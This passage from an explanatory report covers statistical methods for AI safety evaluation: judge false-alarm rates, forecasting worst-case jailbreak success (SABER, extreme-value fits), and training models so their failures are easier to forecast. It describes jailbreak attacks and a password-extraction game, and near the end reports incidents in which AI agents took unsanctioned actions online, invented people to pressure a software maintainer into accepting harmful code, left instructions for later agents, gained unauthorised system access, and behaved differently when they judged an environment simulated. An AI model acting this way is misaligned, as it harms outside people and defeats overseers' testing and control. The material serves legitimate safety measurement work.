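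Real judges can be less accurate than that. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that humans labelled as unsuccessful attacks. The rate was 7.6% for requests about chemical threats and 4.6% for responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often such a judge would flag at least one response from a perfectly safe model if the judge's errors were independent.

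| Share of safe responses wrongly flagged | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| All requests, 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.6% | 4.6% | 38% | 99% |
| Chemical threats, 7.6% | 7.6% | 55% | More than 99.9% |

These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Timm and colleagues split two-thirds of their sample evenly between responses the judge had flagged and responses it hadn't. If flagged responses are less common in practice, the sample contains too many of the judge's false alarms. The rate for chemistry is probably also based on only a few mistakes.

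False alarms also hide real progress. Suppose the judge with a 1% error rate catches every real failure. If a developer cuts a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure among 100 responses drops from 9.5% to 1%. But the chance that the judge flags at least one response drops only from 67% to 64%, a difference that most evaluations are too small to detect.

This objection depends heavily on the judge's errors being independent across responses to the same request. A judge might instead wrongly flag every response to 1% of requests, perhaps because a safe answer has to mention something dangerous, and make no mistakes on the others. The share of requests with at least one false alarm then stays at 1% however many responses the evaluator draws. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, so the percentages in the table are closer to an upper limit than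 to a forecast.

Zaremba and colleagues ran into a systematic grading error. They had an automated attacker rewrite harmful requests, and found little evidence that longer reasoning protected the model. The attacker often removed the harmful intent, so the model could properly answer the new request. The grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted a success for the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to this mismatch.

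Graded scores have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose ten answers all deserve 0.60, and the judge's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 0.45, even though the answers are equally good. This could account for some of the decline in the medical worst-at-k scores. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, DeepSeek-R1's agreement with cancer specialists was 0.601 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only slightly below the specialists' agreement with one another, 0.625.

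Evaluators can correct for this kind of noise by scoring the worst answer again. They use the first set of scores only to pick the answer, then report a new score from a judge whose errors are independent of those in the first set. In the example, the second score would average 0.60, so the false decline would disappear. Using the same model again corrects only for its random errors, because it would repeat any systematic ones.

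For a serious harm, a person should check the automated judge's verdicts. After the judge scores all N responses, a reviewer reads the flagged ones, starting with the lowest score, until one proves harmful or none is left. The reviewer should continue even if the first response is safe, because the one with the next-lowest score can still be harmful.

Checking only the responses that the judge flags takes far less work than reading all of them. With 60 requests and 100 responses to each, a judge with a 2.3% error rate would raise about 138 false alarms if all 6,000 responses were safe. A person could read those 138 in a few days at most and find that a result that looked alarming was reassuring.

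Human review reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, a safe model still appears to fail in about 11% of sets of 100 responses, compared with 90% before the review. Reviewers who know that the judge flagged every response they see may also agree with it too readily. Mixing in unflagged responses, without saying which is which, reduces that tendency.

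If the judge rates a dangerous response as safe, a reviewer who reads only flagged responses never sees it, and the reported minimum is too high. A random sample of unflagged responses can show whether the judge often makes this mistake, but it will usually miss a mistake that happens once in thousands of responses.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by checking outcomes with a program, as the customer-service tests do. But these checks also produce errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts. If 1% of attempts failed for that reason alone, a perfect agent would complete all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks.

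## Forecasting the worst response from a limited number of samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand responses and then release it to users who generate millions. The test responses cannot directly show how bad the worst of those millions will be, so the developer has to forecast it. Any forecast requires an assumption about the unsampled responses. The simplest assumption, that every prompt has the same failure rate, can be badly wrong.

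Suppose a model fails on an average of 1% of its responses. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, 100 tries per prompt produce at least one failure on 63% of prompts. If half the prompts fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries produce a failure on only 43% of prompts. After 1,000 tries, the figures are almost 100% and 50%. Forecasting from the average alone overstates how many prompts an attacker can break, because many of the tries go to prompts that never fail.

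Estimating a separate rate for each prompt tends to cause the opposite error. A prompt that fails 0.2% of the time has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 100 test responses. The evaluator then estimates a rate of zero and predicts that the prompt will never fail, although it has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 responses. A good forecast has to allow for failures on prompts that haven't failed in testing, without assuming that all of them eventually will.

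### Fitting the spread of failure rates

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that assumes the failure rate $\theta$ varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

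Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$, the chance that a prompt gets through N tries without a failure, over the Beta distribution gives the share of prompts that are still unbroken:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large N. The forecast risk, the proportion of prompts with at least one failure in N tries, is one minus this share.

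The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the risk grows. Ten times as many tries multiply the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.1 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.69 for $\alpha = 0.16$. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have rates close to zero, so extra tries break few of them. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small $\alpha$ makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula gives the opposite.)

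The table compares three sets of prompts with the same average failure rate. In the third, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 49.5$, so half the prompts fail less than about 0.5% of the time and roughly one in 20 fails more than 4% of the time.

| Failure rates across prompts | Prompts broken in 100 tries | Prompts broken in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| Half 2%, half zero | 43% | 50% |
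| Beta distribution with average 1% | 43% | 78% |

The last two sets look the same after 100 tries by this measure and very different after 1,000. SABER therefore uses the number of failures on each prompt, not just the share of prompts that failed. The evaluator makes n tries per prompt and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. If $A_n$ is the share of prompts that failed at least once in those n tries, the forecast that worked best in most cases is

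$$\widehat{A}_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of prompts fail within 100 tries and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

### How accurate SABER is

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three automated attacks on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini. Text augmentation randomly changes letters and capitalisation. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write suffixes that get past refusals, and Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model that rewrites the request. Two judges scored the responses, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

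For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true risk at 1,000 attempts, then forecast that risk from 100 attempts per request. The next table shows the share of requests broken in 1,000 attempts according to one of the judges, a prompted GPT-4.1-mini. The "separate rates" column is calculated by putting each request's observed failure rate into the formula for a fixed rate.

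| Attack and model | True share | Separate rates | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| ADV-LLM on Llama | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation on Llama | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for separate rates. In five combinations the true share was above 98%, which makes a small error easy. In the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points, compared with 17.2 for separate rates, so its advantage doesn't depend on the easy cases.

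The results also show that a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation succeeds less often than ADV-LLM on the first try but breaks more requests from about the 15th try on. In the fitted curves, ADV-LLM has a higher average success rate than text augmentation (about 27% against 15%) but a lower $\alpha$ (0.16 against 0.37), which means it breaks some requests almost at once and makes little progress on the rest.

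A developer can also invert the formula to estimate how many tries an attacker needs. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that text augmentation would need 466 tries to break 95% of the requests on Llama, and the true number was 484. Two other predictions were off by 12% and 19%.

For a fixed testing budget, adding prompts is often better than adding tries per prompt. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, ten tries on each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$. This only works if the extra prompts come from the same population, since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge.

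The Beta curve is the method's main weakness. It fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. It also assumes that every prompt fails eventually. For the set in which half the prompts never fail, SABER would forecast a risk of nearly 90% at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per prompt, when the true risk is 50%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable prompts, which caps the risk below 100%. But with 100 tries, an evaluator can hardly distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 tries.

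Nine of the 12 forecasts in Feng and colleagues' experiments, however, were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. The experiments also stop at 1,000 tries per request, and the models fail often, with a fitted average failure rate of about 3% even in the safest combination. The experiments did not include the most expensive frontier models. Nobody has shown that the same curve would predict failures that happen once in a million responses.

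### The worst of many different queries

SABER covers an attacker who keeps trying requests from a fixed list. Jones and colleagues forecast a different quantity, the risk from the most dangerous of many different queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the undesired behaviour, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities, so a query can be informative even if it has never produced a failure.

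Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random numbers, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one query in n exceeds, $Q(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$.

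Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log_{10} p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 8 to 6, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast value is 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, or about 4 in 10,000. For the worst of a million queries, the forecast probability is 0.3%.

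Measuring a probability of $10^{-8}$ by repeated sampling would take impractically many samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by choosing one harmful sentence as the target and multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other way of wording the same instructions.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst response among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all their experiments, the forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test samples.

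The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, rather than a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
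| Chance of at least one failure, one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off. The forecast was too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts that assumed a normal distribution.

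The third row of the table matters because the total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful response. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 86%. Making the worst query safer would barely change this figure.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to real use. They sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a response as a success if it contained a key term from the instructions. For the worst query, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much larger. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

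These tests draw the evaluation queries and the later queries from the same source, so they don't cover attackers who learn from the model's refusals or users who find new uses for the model after its release. Jones and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the test and later queries come from the same source. A kind of prompt may be common enough to appear among a million queries but too rare to appear among the 1,000 the developer tests. The highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them underestimates the risk.

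Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They separate the error into three main parts. Random variation in the test scores pushes a line through the ten highest scores too high on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. If the tail is curved, a straight line makes the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

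No method of drawing the line can recover information that the test scores don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. At each training step they split a large set of prompts at random into a small fit set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the first and measure how far it misses the highest scores in the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\widehat{Q}_j - Y_j\big)^2.$$

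Here $Y_j$ is the j-th highest score in the deployment set, $\widehat{Q}_j$ is its forecast, and $w_j$ is a weight. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error.

A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecasting error on held-out prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's training signal only when doing so would lower that prompt's risk.

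The main language-model test is a password game. The system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a password to keep secret, and the other prompts try to extract it. Most use standard jailbreak templates, but 0.32% contain suffixes optimised against the model. A fit set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, whereas a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

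Training for forecastability cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, which makes the error itself about eight times smaller. Training the model directly not to reveal the password cut the squared error less than sixfold, as did correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, so lower risk alone doesn't explain why training for forecastability improved the forecasts more.

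But once a leak is that unlikely, a more accurate forecast of its probability has little practical value. A version of the training that limits how much the model changes gives a better idea of what the method could add. In a harder password game, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 and the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

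The training score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the text. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The method needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has collected. The held-out tests used the same kinds of prompt as the training. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests were artificial. In the first runs on the toxic prompts, both this method and direct safety training made the models' ordinary replies collapse. A corrected penalty, used in the gentler version, prevented this.

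### Ten runs out of 122

A recent incident shows how easily a count of failures can lead to a misleading forecast. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with AI agents, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into publicly used software and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

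Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%. At that rate, 20 new runs would include at least one such run about 82% of the time. The evidence doesn't support this forecast, although the arithmetic is correct. Even splitting the runs by model changes the answer a good deal.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Chance of at least one in 20 runs, at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 99% |
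| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 44% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models together | 122 | 10 | 82% |

The combined figure doesn't describe any of these models. The separate figures aren't reliable forecasts either, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If one run sets off several others, the ten runs provide much less information than ten independent failures would.

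Conditions also differed between runs. AISI used two versions of the exercise, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task, so the mistake doesn't explain every case. In all the runs, AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The public versions of these models run under different conditions.

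The runs show that the behaviour is possible, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Estimating a usable rate would require many runs of one model on one correctly specified task, with no way for one agent to leave anything behind for the next.

### When a test finds no failures

If n independent responses contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A model that fails at that rate has about a 5% chance of producing n responses without a failure. For example, 3,000 responses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000.

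Testing directly for rare harms therefore requires a very large number of responses. To be 95% confident that a million uses have at most a 5% chance of producing any failure, a developer would need to see nearly 60 million test responses without a failure. The forecasting methods need far fewer responses, but only because they rely on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that samples are independent. Suppose a developer draws 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and finds no failures among the 10,000 responses. The model is probably quite safe on those prompts. But the test includes only 100 prompts, so the model could still always fail on up to about 3% of all prompts.

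Even a much larger sample can miss dangerous prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million queries. A test with a million queries would probably not include it, while a deployment with ten billion would include it about 100 times. If attackers write new prompts after the release, the test and deployment prompts no longer come from the same distribution, and the $3/n$ bound no longer applies.

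In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's pre-release tests had not indicated behaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no solution within its permitted scope. More samples from those tests would not have filled that gap. Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

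A search can miss a failure that is already in the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity. This is useful evidence about past behaviour, but it depends on how reliably the automated search detects such incidents.

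A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Tests can understate or overstate the risk, because a model might be more careful if it expects someone to be watching, or more reckless if it believes that nothing is real. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. That 30% could overstate the danger in real use if the models would have stopped when they believed the target was real.

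But a model that says it is in a simulation might act the same way outside one. Anthropic reran parts of the original Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
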